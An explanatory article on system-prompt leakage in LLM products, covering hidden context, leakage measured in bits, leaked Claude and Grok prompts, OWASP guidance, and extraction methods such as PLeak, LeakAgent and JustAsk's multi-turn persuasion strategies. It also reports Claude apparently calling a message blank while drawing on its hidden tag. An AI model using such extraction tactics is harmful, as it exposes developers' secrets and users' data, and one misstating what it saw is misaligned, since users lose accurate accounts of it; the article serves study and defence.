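# How LLM systems leak system prompts and other hidden context, and how designs limit it

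## What is hidden context, and who is meant not to see it?

A large language model (LLM) produces text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from the text before it. That preceding text is the model's context. In a chatbot, the user types only some of it. The software around the model supplies the rest, including instructions from the product's developer, earlier turns of the conversation, documents from a database, and the output of programs that the model has called. The developer's instructions are called the system prompt. They usually come first and set the model's role, rules and tools, and most products do not show them to users.

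Developers and users both have reasons to hide parts of the context. A shop may not want rivals to read the instructions behind its sales assistant. A man who lets an assistant read his email does not want everyone who writes to him to find out what else is in the inbox. Protected context is the part of the context that a given observer should not learn, and an observer is any person or program that sees some effect of the model's work. What counts as protected depends on the observer, so the man's bank balance is protected context when the observer is one of his correspondents but not when it is the man himself.

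### One sequence of tokens

From outside, a conversation looks like a list of separate messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, gives every message a role: "system" for text that OpenAI adds, "developer" for the application's builder, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model's replies, and "tool" for the output of programs. Most researchers use "system prompt" to cover both system and developer messages. The roles are ranked, so a developer's instruction overrides a user's, and tool output has no authority by default.

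Before the model runs, software joins these messages into a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model takes as input. Special tokens mark where each message begins and which role it has. These markers are only a convention. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of how role labels affect whether models flag errors, reports that different model families use entirely different tokens for the same role.

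A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens in the sequence, whatever their role, when it computes each new one. Every output token can therefore depend on all of the hidden text. A system prompt has to affect the output to be useful, but this dependence also makes it possible for hidden text to leak.

Models learn how to treat the markers through training, which has not made them strict boundaries. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built classifiers that read a model's internal state and estimate which role the model has assigned to each token. In a test on a short conversation about gardening, the style of the text outweighed its markers. Text in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under its correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% when the researchers wrapped the entire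 conversation in markers for user text.

Conventional computers separate instructions from data better than language models do. An operating system can make memory that holds code read-only and memory that holds data non-executable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an equivalent for language models, "if attainable", as an open research problem. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the model's architecture so that it represents instructions and data differently from the start. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a theorem that models cannot reliably separate instructions from data if they process trusted and untrusted text together. The theorem does not cover designs with two separate encoders that connect only through a constrained interface.

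A perfect solution to that problem would stop instructions in a web page from controlling the model, but it would not keep a system prompt secret. The model would still compute its answers from the system prompt, so somebody who studied the answers could learn about the prompt.

### What sits in the hidden part

Developer instructions are the best-known kind of hidden context. Tool definitions are another, since a system or developer message normally lists each program the model can call, with notes on what it does and how to call it. Many applications also retrieve passages from private files and paste them in. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) write that agents (models that act through tools on a user's behalf) need to hold calendars, credentials, health records and financial data to be useful. Always-on assistants keep such things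 in memory files that become part of the context. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) adds internal configuration and anything one agent receives from another, which can include the other agent's instructions.

Some developers also put credentials in hidden context. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a popular travel-planning application whose system prompt contained the access key for a commercial map service.

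Some context is hidden from developers as well as users. OpenAI may insert system messages that the developer does not know about. It also withholds the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text that some models write before they answer) from both groups, except perhaps in summary. Developers withhold their instructions from users, who typically see their own messages, the replies and sometimes the tool calls and their results.

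OpenAI compares the system prompt to a customer-service agent's training manual, which the agent uses to answer questions but does not hand over. The model can share some facts by default, such as which tools it has, but not the full text, or a paraphrase or outline from which a reader could reconstruct it. This standard is demanding because it covers what a reader can work out as well as what the model quotes.

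### Four observers

**The user who chats** sees the replies and can send any message. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) tests whether models reveal a made-up secret planted in the system prompt. Its attacker can switch languages, spread an attempt over several turns and react to refusals, but has no access to the model's weights. *The Model's Tell* (2026) assumes that the attacker also knows what type of text the application protects, but not its content. Some services also show other output, such as the reasoning text or the probabilities of individual tokens. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers by the access they need and identifies the application's input box as the widest attack surface, since anyone can type into it.

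**Someone who writes a web page or email that an agent reads** may never see a reply, but can see anything the agent sends them, such as a request to their web server, a message to their address, or a form filled in with the user's details. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent looking up a tax credit finds a page that recommends an "instant" eligibility check. The page's link has the user's social security number and income written into the address, so if the agent opens it, the server receives both. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) studies a limited version of this attacker, who can influence a document that the agent will consult (such as a vendor instruction or an audit note) and can guess which fields the agent's tools expect, but controls neither the tools nor the application's policy.

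Such an author usually relies on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that a model reads so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. This works because the page and the user's request arrive in the same token sequence, with only markers and training to separate them. Many researchers also use the term when a user types instructions meant to override the developer's, and call the version hidden in a page or email "indirect". Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send data out, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where their classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. An attacker may use injection for extraction, which means getting a model to state its protected context. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) rightly distinguishes the two, since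 success at one does not establish success at the other.

**A sandboxed component** is an observer inside the system. In larger applications, a privileged component holds protected context or powerful tools, while the designer restricts another component because it is untrusted or handles untrusted content. The restricted component receives whatever the privileged one sends it, and can also detect when and how often it is called. The simplest case is a third-party tool. *ContextLeak* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a malicious tool on a public platform and waits for users to install it. The attacker, who doesn't need to see the chat, aims to make the agent choose this tool for a task and then pass its own context to the tool as input.

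**A co-tenant or network eavesdropper** has to infer hidden context from timing or packet size, without reading any text. A co-tenant is another customer whose requests run on the same servers and who can time those requests. A network eavesdropper sees encrypted packets, but encryption doesn't normally hide their size or timing. Timing and packet size are called side channels because they can reveal information although nobody designed them to. The components around a model can create side channels even if the model works as intended. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a filter meant to stop a model from repeating its training data could reveal private keys in that data, including keys the model had never memorised.

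### Leakage in bits

Information theory offers a better test for leaks than whether the model stated the secret, which is too narrow for observers this different. If S is the secret and Y is whatever the observer sees, Y leaks information about S when seeing Y changes the odds on S.

The size of the leak is a difference between two uncertainties. The entropy H(S) measures the observer's uncertainty beforehand: it is the sum, over all possible secrets, of p × log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each. The conditional entropy H(S|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, averaged over everything the observer might have seen. The leak is the mutual information:

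I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y)

Suppose a system prompt contains one of eight discount codes, all equally likely. The user's uncertainty about the code is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If an answer rules out four of the codes, log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the answer leaked 1 bit. This can happen without the answer mentioning a code, for example if the model writes longer replies when its prompt contains one of the first four. An answer that rules out no codes but makes four of them three times as likely as the other four leaves about 2.81 bits of uncertainty, so it leaks about 0.19 bits. When leakage is zero, nothing the observer sees depends on the secret, a property that security researchers call noninterference.

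Small leaks can together reveal a whole secret. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) shows that if each exchange leaks at most ℓ bits on average, learning the whole secret takes at least H(S)/ℓ exchanges. At 0.05 bits per exchange, learning the whole discount code would take at least 60 questions. Designs that set a leak budget, a fixed limit on the bits that may leak, rely on the same reasoning.

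Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how many fewer queries an attack needs when a service reveals more of a model's output. They tested three kinds of attack, including system-prompt leakage, on seven models. Attackers who saw only the answer text needed about a thousand queries. Seeing token probabilities cut that to about a hundred, and seeing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. For attacks that adapted to the replies, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the bits leaked per query.

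Their bits estimate what a reply reveals about whether the attack succeeds, while the bits defined above measure what it reveals about the text of the prompt. Their theoretical minimum of log₂(1/ε)/I queries for an error rate of ε also looks wrong as a general claim, though the measured trend does not depend on it. If a reply states a one-bit secret outright, it leaks one bit and the attack succeeds in one query, but the formula gives a minimum of about ten queries for an error rate of one in a thousand.

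Measuring leakage as an average can also understate the risk that the whole secret gets out. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) compares two programs that handle a random secret number, here taken to be 64 bits long. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits. Measured by mutual information, the first is slightly safer, leaking about 8.2 bits against 9. But an observer of the first program learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second has a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing it. A chatbot that refuses seven requests and recites its prompt on the eighth resembles the first program. Smith proposes using min-entropy instead, which considers only the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. That is probably the more important measure for an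 access key.

### Four routes out

The most obvious leak is when the model's output contains the protected text, whether word for word, paraphrased or translated, and the observer reads it. A defender can at least search the output for this kind of leak, most easily when the copy is exact.

In the second case, inference from content, the observer works out the secret from answers that never state it. Fairoze and colleagues told eight commercial models to protect a random number and then gave them ordinary, unrelated tasks. All eight refused every direct request for the number. A two-digit number holds 6.64 bits, and after a trained decoder had processed Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies to the unrelated tasks, only 0.54 bits of uncertainty remained. A reviewer checking those replies for the secret would have passed them. The decoder's task was easier because it had been trained on that specific model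 and had the number of digits in advance. Inversion, which reconstructs a whole prompt from ordinary outputs or output probabilities, also belongs in this category.

Timing and length are a third route for leaks. A user in the chat can also see length in the text and exploit it, but it belongs with timing because both can remain visible to someone who cannot read the conversation.

The last route is between components, when an agent copies protected context into a tool's input, a web request or a message to another agent. The leak is complete before the user sees any reply. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes the standard layout that permits this, in which one component merges trusted instructions and outside content into a single flat context, and the model's output can trigger requests to the open internet. A filter that checks only the chat window misses leaks through these channels.

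## What do system prompts contain, and does it matter if they leak?

Users have been getting chatbots to recite their system prompts for almost as long as the products have existed, and some developers now publish theirs. *A List of Leaked System Prompts* (Rickard, 2023) lists leaks from Snap, Bing, ChatGPT, Perplexity and GitHub Copilot Chat. Snap's prompt told its assistant to act as a kind, smart and creative friend, and not to tell users that it was pretending.

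Prompts have grown much longer since then. In May 2025 Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, extracted a 16,739-word prompt from Anthropic's Claude (word count from The AI Download's *Claude's System Prompt*). A year later, Kevin Schaul's Washington Post article *See the hidden rules behind AI* covered Johnson's collection of prompts. They range from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek summary of the article.

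### Facts, rules and tools

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the official system prompt for one Claude model, starts with product facts: which models exist, what developers must call them in code, and where to send customers with billing questions. The model could not have learned some of this in training. For example, in June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two other models to comply with US export controls. The prompt includes this so that Claude will not deny it when a user asks.

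Safety rules take up much of the rest. Claude must not write malware, even for teaching, or give precise diet figures to someone who shows signs of an eating disorder. Some rules are very specific, such as one to replace an eating-disorder helpline that has shut down with a working one. There are also style rules, under which Claude should ask no more than one question per reply and avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward".

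Developers add many of the odder lines in system prompts to fix faults in a model's behavior. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt*, found these "hotfixes" throughout the prompt Johnson extracted in 2025 and wondered how Anthropic kept track of them. The system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, forbids mentioning goblins, trolls, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI reportedly added that rule after users noticed that its models kept bringing up goblins. Editing a prompt is much quicker and cheaper than retraining a model, so a developer can fix a fault like this within hours of hearing about it.

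Developers also use system prompts to fix more serious problems. In a safety report on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, Anthropic reports some regressions in how they responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and says that changes to the system prompt of its own chat product largely fixed them. But Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index page for its official prompts, states that prompt updates do not apply to its API, which other companies use to build on Claude. Those companies therefore don't get the fixes unless they write their own.

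Tool definitions and, in agents, "skills" (written procedures for particular jobs) take up the most space in system prompts. Developers rarely publish these parts, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from extracted prompts.

### Claude Fable 5.2: 31,881 characters or 953,659?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and posted an official system prompt the same day. Within hours, Pliny, a pseudonymous hacker who specialises in getting models to break their rules, posted a far longer text. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the official text at 31,881 characters and Pliny's at 953,659, so by its count Anthropic had published 3.3% of the whole.

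The report includes no confirmation from Anthropic, and its tone is sensational, so the extraction should be treated as unconfirmed. Zvi also puts Pliny's text at about 950,000 characters in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, but he cites the same extraction without checking it.

Even if Pliny's text is entirely genuine, it covers much more than the official one. Anthropic says on its index page that it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. According to 凤凰网, Pliny's text has about 196,000 characters on behaviour, memory and safety, 330,000 defining 128 tools, and 428,000 of instructions for 44 skills. The definition of one tool, which displays small web applications, is 37,794 characters long, more than the entire official prompt. It is fairer to compare the official text with only the 196,000 characters of rules, which makes the ratio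 about six to one instead of thirty to one.

It also seems unlikely that every conversation starts with all of this. At about four characters per token, 953,659 characters is roughly 240,000 tokens, a quarter of Fable 5.2's context window. At the $8 per million input tokens that Zvi quotes, processing it once would cost nearly two dollars before any discount for reuse. Agents commonly load the full instructions for a skill only when a task needs that skill. So Pliny may have assembled a library that Claude loads only in part, in which case the system prompt for any one chat would be much smaller.

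The source of the text is also unclear. The report says that Pliny broke into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Four months earlier, Anthropic announced in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. It would be strange for that prompt now to contain 196,000 characters of general rules and procedures for booking restaurants by phone and renewing prescriptions. The extraction may combine material from several products.

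Copies of earlier prompts have also varied. In June 2026, AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* described a leaked Fable 5 prompt of 1,585 lines. The copy in Johnson's repository, which Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* used, has 3,826. The difference doesn't prove either copy false, because line counts depend on formatting and two users with different features switched on can receive different prompts.

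### Is a prompt property?

F5's *LLM07*, training material from a security vendor, compares losing a system prompt to losing a proprietary application's source code. On this view, the main harm is that a competitor can quickly copy instructions that a company spent months working out.

The Fable 5.2 skills, if genuine, show what a rival might gain from a leak. In the skill for booking a table by phone, Claude checks the user's calendar first and prepares two or three alternative times. It hangs up and reports back if the hold lasts more than two or three minutes. When a person answers, its first sentence must say that it is an AI assistant calling on a user's behalf. Someone had to work out these instructions, probably by watching calls go wrong, and a rival with a capable model and a phone line could use them right away.

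The comparison with source code is too strong, because a prompt's effect depends on the model and tools it is used with, whereas source code does the same thing on anyone's computer. The phone-booking skill, for example, is useless without software that places calls. Prompts also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's decision to throw out most of the Claude Code prompt suggests that many instructions written for one generation of models are unnecessary for the next. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) describes prompts as having to keep up with constantly changing models and products. Changes between versions may be more useful to a competitor than the wording, since they can show which features are coming and which faults the developer is fixing.

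In February 2025, OpenEvidence, whose product answers doctors' clinical questions, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts, claiming that its system prompt was a trade secret. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had gained access with another person's medical credentials and used prompt injection to extract the prompt. It also brought a claim under the federal anti-hacking statute.

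US trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is not generally known, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. An owner would struggle to show this for a chatbot that recites its instructions to anyone. ChatGPT recited its instructions to at least one user in July 2024 in reply to a greeting, according to Inquirer's *ChatGPT rules* (2024), before OpenAI blocked it. The law also allows reverse engineering but not misrepresentation, so a court could give more weight to how a person got into the service than to what they typed. Someone who signs in under their own name and asks clever questions has a much better argument that they were only studying a product on the market than someone who signs in under a false one.

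### OWASP: a prompt should not guard anything

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, gave prompt leakage its own entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications. OWASP says developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, so a leak does serious damage only if the developer has already made another mistake.

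A leak most clearly matters when the prompt contains credentials. If a prompt includes a database password, anyone who extracts the prompt can immediately log in to the database without any further attack on the model. This harm is also the easiest to prevent, since the developer can keep the password in software that the model never reads.

The other security harm is that a leaked prompt can help with later attacks, though this takes more steps and is less certain. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot prompt states that a customer may transfer at most $5,000 a day, and suggests that an attacker who learns this could get around the limit. But that is possible only if the bank relies on the chatbot to enforce the limit. If the bank's payment server checks every transfer, the attacker learns only what the limit is, which the bank probably publishes in its terms and conditions.

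In a second OWASP example, a prompt forbids offensive content, external links and code execution. The attacker extracts the prompt, sees which instructions block the attack, and writes an injection to override them. Knowing the wording does help the attacker here, though how much would have to be measured. It may not be decisive, because OWASP also argues that an attacker who never sees the prompt can find out most of its restrictions by using the application and watching what it refuses.

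The reports about Fable 5.2 contain an example of each kind of rule. When Claude works on a user's own computer, commands that delete files return an error until the user approves them in a pop-up window. Without approval, Claude can only move the files into a folder for the user to clear out. An attacker who reads about this restriction still can't delete anything. Claude must also refuse to trade shares, transfer money or enter real passwords, even when the user authorises it in the chat. As reported, this second rule is an instruction to the model. Unless Anthropic enforces it elsewhere too, it holds only as long as the model obeys, and someone who knows its wording can look for cases it doesn't cover.

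OWASP recommends that developers enforce permissions outside the model, in software that behaves the same way every time and can be audited. It also suggests using a separate program to inspect the model's output, and separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access. It says that training a model not to reveal its prompt can help, but does not guarantee that the prompt will stay secret.

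This advice is right about passwords and payment limits, but it applies less well to much of what real prompts contain. A server that enforces payment limits can't judge whether a reply to a distressed user is kind or whether Claude has given too many diet figures, and Anthropic made its self-harm fix by changing the prompt. Rules like these will stay in prompts for now. Developers might as well write them as if everyone could read them, since secrecy adds little.

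### Publishing the prompt

Anthropic appears to make that assumption for part of its prompt text. The official Opus 5 prompt sets out its rules on weapons and child safety at length. It also names the six automatic reminders that Anthropic may insert into a conversation, for instance when a classifier detects a problem, and warns Claude that users may forge such messages. An attacker can read all this without having to extract it. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to one of them had made Grok raise claims about "white genocide" in unrelated conversations.

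The argument for publishing system prompts is that a few lines can change what a product tells millions of people, and those people should be able to see them. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, for example, xAI deleted an instruction that told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. After complaints that Grok based its answers on Elon Musk's posts, xAI added an instruction not to rely on Musk's or xAI's views when a user asks for Grok's opinion on a contested political question. Someone who saw only Grok's answers could suspect such influences but would struggle to prove them.

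*Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026), from the German research centre RC Trust, summarises a study by Neumann, Pi and Singh that analysed 1,309 real system prompts and asked users about them. Of the participants, 89% wanted more transparency about system prompts and 79% wanted some control over them. It is easy to agree in a study that transparency is good, and few people will ever read 30,000 characters of instructions, but a few readers may be enough if they tell everyone else what they find.

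One of those readers, the programmer Simon Willison, keeps a public history of Anthropic's official prompts so that anyone can compare versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found that the prompt for Fable 5.1 had gained a long ban on reproducing lyrics. He suspected a connection with a lawsuit by two music publishers that had been in the news days before.

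That kind of inference is unreliable when the official texts are incomplete. Johnson's collection from four months earlier already contained a rule that Claude must never reproduce song lyrics, not even a verse. If his copy is accurate, the ban predates news of the lawsuit, and Anthropic had kept it in a part of the prompt that it does not publish. The lawsuit may still explain why the rule became longer and moved into the core text.

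Anthropic's published Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentioned a tool that lets Claude end a conversation, but when Willison asked about the tool, Claude described detailed rules for using it. Claude said the rules came from one of several blocks that Anthropic adds depending on which features are on, including memory, past chats and web search. Models can invent such explanations, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it publishes only one version of the core prompt. The company's index page gives no reason for leaving out the other versions.

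Developers who build on these models can face the same problem. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, without a system prompt of his own, and got the right answer (*46 posts tagged “system-prompts”*). When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the right date in French. The model must have received the date, most likely from a hidden prompt that OpenAI had placed ahead of his.

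Extraction remains useful when companies publish only part of their system prompts, because it is one of the few ways an outsider can check whether an official text is complete. Pliny's text, for example, reportedly says that Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable 5.2 at optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips, and instructs the model to doubt its own judgement on such tasks. Customers who pay for help with that work would want to know if this is true. They cannot find out from an unconfirmed leak, so the gap in the official text does Anthropic little good either.

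The three positions conflict less than they seem to. OWASP's advice concerns what a prompt protects, and a company can follow all of it and still hide its prompt from competitors. Anthropic publishes its own core prompt but also offers business customers a guide to reducing prompt leaks, which Tech Dev Notes (2026) lists among Anthropic's developer documentation. A start-up whose whole product is a good prompt and someone else's model has more to lose from copying than Anthropic does.

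### May a model deny that it has a prompt?

OpenAI and Anthropic let their models keep a system prompt confidential but not lie about it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows a model to withhold confidential instructions but not to make false statements about them. Anthropic's constitution, a public document from January 2026 that describes how Claude should think and behave, allows Claude to decline to share a system prompt. It also tells Claude to basically never lie. Claude can therefore reply that it has instructions it will not repeat, but it should not claim to have none, even if a developer asks it to.

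The rule takes very little secrecy away from developers. Nearly every product has a system prompt, so telling a user that one exists reveals almost nothing. A false denial would do more harm, because users who later saw the prompt would have reason to doubt the model's other statements about itself.

System prompts are still allowed to tell a model to withhold information, and some do. Pliny's text reportedly tells Claude not to mention its memory when it uses details from earlier chats, so that users don't feel watched. Claude can follow this instruction without saying anything false, but doing so hides where an answer came from. Johnson told the Post that you sometimes realise a model isn't being honest with you because its instructions tell it to behave that way.

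Models may also break the honesty rule without being told to. Claude's web interface attaches a hidden tag to each message to set how hard the model should think. Shortly after posting the Fable 5.2 text, Pliny put a sentence about liking turtles inside that tag. 凤凰网 reports that Claude twice told him his message was blank. He then asked it to guess an animal he liked, and it answered with a turtle. Claude may have meant only that he had typed nothing outside the tag, and "I like turtles" is an old internet joke that a model might produce by chance. If the answer was not chance, Claude revealed the hidden text indirectly after saying the message was blank.

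## How do attackers get a model to reveal its system prompt?

Most attackers ask for the system prompt, though often indirectly. The prompt is already in the model's context, so the model can recite it without having to find it or break into anything. Copying is also among the easiest tasks for a language model. Once a model has written the first few words of a passage from earlier in its context, the best prediction for each further word is the one that came next in that passage, and models usually give that word a very high probability.

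Training is the only safeguard inside the model against revealing the system prompt. Developers train models to keep instructions confidential, but also to be helpful and do what users ask. A request can trigger these other trained preferences strongly enough to override confidentiality.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts extraction requests by the weakness they exploit, using a distinction from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's 2023 analysis of safety training. One weakness is competing objectives, where the request makes a refusal look unhelpful. The user may claim to be an auditor with a deadline tomorrow, offer something in exchange, or say that rival models have already shared their instructions.

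The other is mismatched generalisation. Models learn to refuse from examples, and a request can take a form the examples did not cover, such as a translation, an encoded message or a half-finished configuration file. The model can often still carry out the request, because it can translate and complete documents in more forms than its refusal training covered. Perplexity's search assistant, for instance, resisted direct requests but described the scope of its work when the questions avoided the words "system prompt".

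These weaknesses need different fixes. A developer can train a model to refuse more forms of request, but training can't cover every possible form. Strengthening the model's preference for secrecy is riskier, because too strong a preference may also make it refuse to tell a customer what it can do.

### Hand-written requests

The earliest attackers wrote their requests by hand and published collections of the ones that worked. People still add to these collections, and the requests in them still work on most small applications. The best evidence comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, which tested requests from open-source security communities on 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent-building services of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

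Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked. The rate ranged from 81% on the most resistant platform to 93.5% on the least resistant. A leak counted if the developer confirmed it, or if the same request produced consistent content in at least seven of ten tries and two people who reviewed the logs independently agreed. An application apparently needed to fail against only one request in the collection to count, so 89% is the success rate of an attacker who can try many requests, not of a single request. Most of these applications are custom assistants that developers built on someone else's platform, so the figure may not apply to the large companies' own chatbots.

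Every leaked prompt contained enough of the application's instructions for a rival to copy what the application did. Some also exposed details of internal workflows (5.1%), private documents (4.7%), or the developer's personal details, such as a phone number or home address (2.9%). Credentials and similar access details appeared in 1.6%, or about 17 applications. In a few cases, mostly on one platform, the leaked text included the platform's own rules for resisting attacks.

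All six companies acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem a medium-severity vulnerability. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety issues fit poorly in a programme that pays for bug reports, since they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction telling the model not to reveal its prompt. The researchers don't report how many of the 136 applications that held out had one too, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether such instructions help. Any benefit was limited, though, because even if all 136 had one, about 553 of the 689 applications with such an instruction (80%) still leaked. Zheng and colleagues compared the same models with and without a similar instruction and found little benefit.

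To find out why the instructions fail, the researchers behind the survey looked inside three small open models, two from Meta's Llama family and one from Mistral. They gave each model 200,000 combinations of system prompt, protective instruction and attack. For each token it writes, a model divides its attention among the earlier tokens, and the researchers measured how much went to the protective instruction compared with the attack:

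DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A_def is the average attention on the instruction's tokens, and A_adv is the average attention on the attack's tokens. The ratio of A_def to A_adv tended to be lower when an attack succeeded than when it failed, and this difference was already present at the first token of the reply.

The researchers attribute the gap to how a model computes attention. The model scores each earlier token for relevance to what it is about to write, then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials (softmax). Tokens in the attack tend to score slightly higher because they are part of the message the model is answering, and the exponential turns that small difference into a larger difference in attention.

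This explanation is plausible, but the measurements don't show that low attention causes the leak. A model that complied for some other reason would probably also attend more to the request. The three models have only seven or eight billion parameters each, and larger models with more training in confidentiality may behave differently.

### PLeak: optimising on a substitute

A person can try a few dozen phrasings in an afternoon. *PLeak* (2024) was the first method to automate the search for phrasings that work. The attacker can't see inside the target application, so they run a substitute model with "shadow" system prompts that they already know. Because they have the substitute's weights, they can calculate how changing any word of the request would affect the probability that the model recites its prompt. PLeak makes the changes that most increase that probability, then repeats the calculation.

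Searching for a request that extracts the whole prompt at once is hard, because almost no small change to the request makes the model more likely to recite several hundred words. PLeak therefore uses incremental search, which first optimises the request until the substitute model outputs the first tokens of its shadow prompts, then extends the target output step by step to the full text. The attacker sends the finished requests to the real application and post-processes the replies to recover the prompt.

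*PLeak* recovered the exact system prompts of 68% of 50 real applications on Poe, counting even one wrong word as a failure, and did better there than hand-written requests. But the method depends on the target model reacting to a request much as the substitute model did, and newer models seem to differ more in how they react.

Zheng and colleagues later tested PLeak on four commercial models, using a known 1,168-token prompt and allowing three attempts on each. They scored the results by semantic similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. PLeak scored 0.766 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.454 on GPT-4o. Raccoon, a catalogue of hand-written requests also from 2024, scored 0.950 and 0.701 on the same models. In this test, optimised requests no longer outperformed hand-written ones, but Zheng and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have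 tuned PLeak as carefully as its inventors would have.

### LeakAgent: training an attacker

*LeakAgent* (2024) replaces the word-by-word search with a second language model that learns to write attacks through reinforcement learning. The attacking model sends the target a request, and a reward function scores how much hidden text the reply reveals. Training then makes the attacking model more likely to write requests like those that scored well.

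The attacker needs only the target's replies, not access to its weights. A model trained with reinforcement learning can settle on the first trick that earns a decent score and stop looking for better ones. LeakAgent adjusts the decoding temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and this should help keep its requests varied.

In its own experiments, *LeakAgent* outperformed hand-written requests, PLeak-style optimisation, and fuzzing, which generates attacks by altering existing ones in many ways. The requests it learned also worked on models it had not trained against. Developers can train a model on the same requests to teach it what to refuse.

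Calculating the reward, however, requires knowing the real prompt, so the attacker must train on prompts they already have and hope that the resulting attacks work on others. Zheng and colleagues object that LeakAgent was trained on only 87 prompts, all of them harmless and none with the defences that a developer worried about leaks would add.

### JustAsk: choosing among 28 strategies

Zheng and colleagues started their project after Claude Code recited its own system prompt on request and then helped extract its subagents' prompts. In their program, JustAsk, a coding agent runs the attack, choosing from a fixed set of 28 strategies. It needs neither training prompts nor a substitute model.

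Fourteen of the strategies use a single message, such as one that asks for the instructions in a structured format or invites the model to reflect on the principles it follows. The other fourteen use several messages. In one, the attacker starts with a small, harmless question and makes each request slightly larger than the last. In another, the attacker makes an excessive demand, accepts the refusal, and then asks for something that seems modest by comparison.

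The agent picks a strategy with a rule from the theory of gambling on slot machines, where a player must decide how long to stay with a machine that has paid out before trying others. For each strategy s it calculates an upper confidence bound:

UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c √(ln N / nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the fraction of attempts with that strategy that have succeeded, nₛ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the number of attempts across all strategies. The success rate r̄ₛ favours strategies that have worked. The square root adds a bonus for uncertainty. This bonus shrinks each time the agent tries the strategy and slowly grows while it tries others. The constant c, set to √2, weights the bonus.

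Suppose the agent has made 20 attempts. A strategy that succeeded once in four tries scores 0.25 + 1.22 = 1.47. A strategy that failed on its only try scores 0 + 2.45 = 2.45, so the agent tries it again, since one failure is little evidence against it. The agent then writes a request using the chosen strategy, sends it, judges the reply and updates the numbers.

The rule may have less influence than its prominence suggests. In the algorithm printed by Zheng and colleagues, every count starts at zero, and by the usual convention untried strategies go before tried ones. The agent has 28 strategies but only 20 attempts per model, so it would run out of attempts before repeating any strategy. The printed algorithm also stops at the first success, so while it is running, every strategy it has tried on that model has a success rate of zero. The actual program may work differently, and the agent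 also reasons about the target in ordinary language before it acts, which could matter more than the formula.

Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk against 41 models in January 2026 and report that it succeeded on all of them. Success meant that repeated answers agreed with each other; it did not require a match with the real prompt. Closed models, which outsiders can use only through their makers' services, took an average of 4.8 turns. Models with downloadable weights took 2.4, and versions that enthusiasts had fine-tuned took 1.3. For 33 of the models, a single request to reflect on their own guidelines was enough. The other eight, mostly from OpenAI's GPT family, needed longer conversations, and one took 11 turns.

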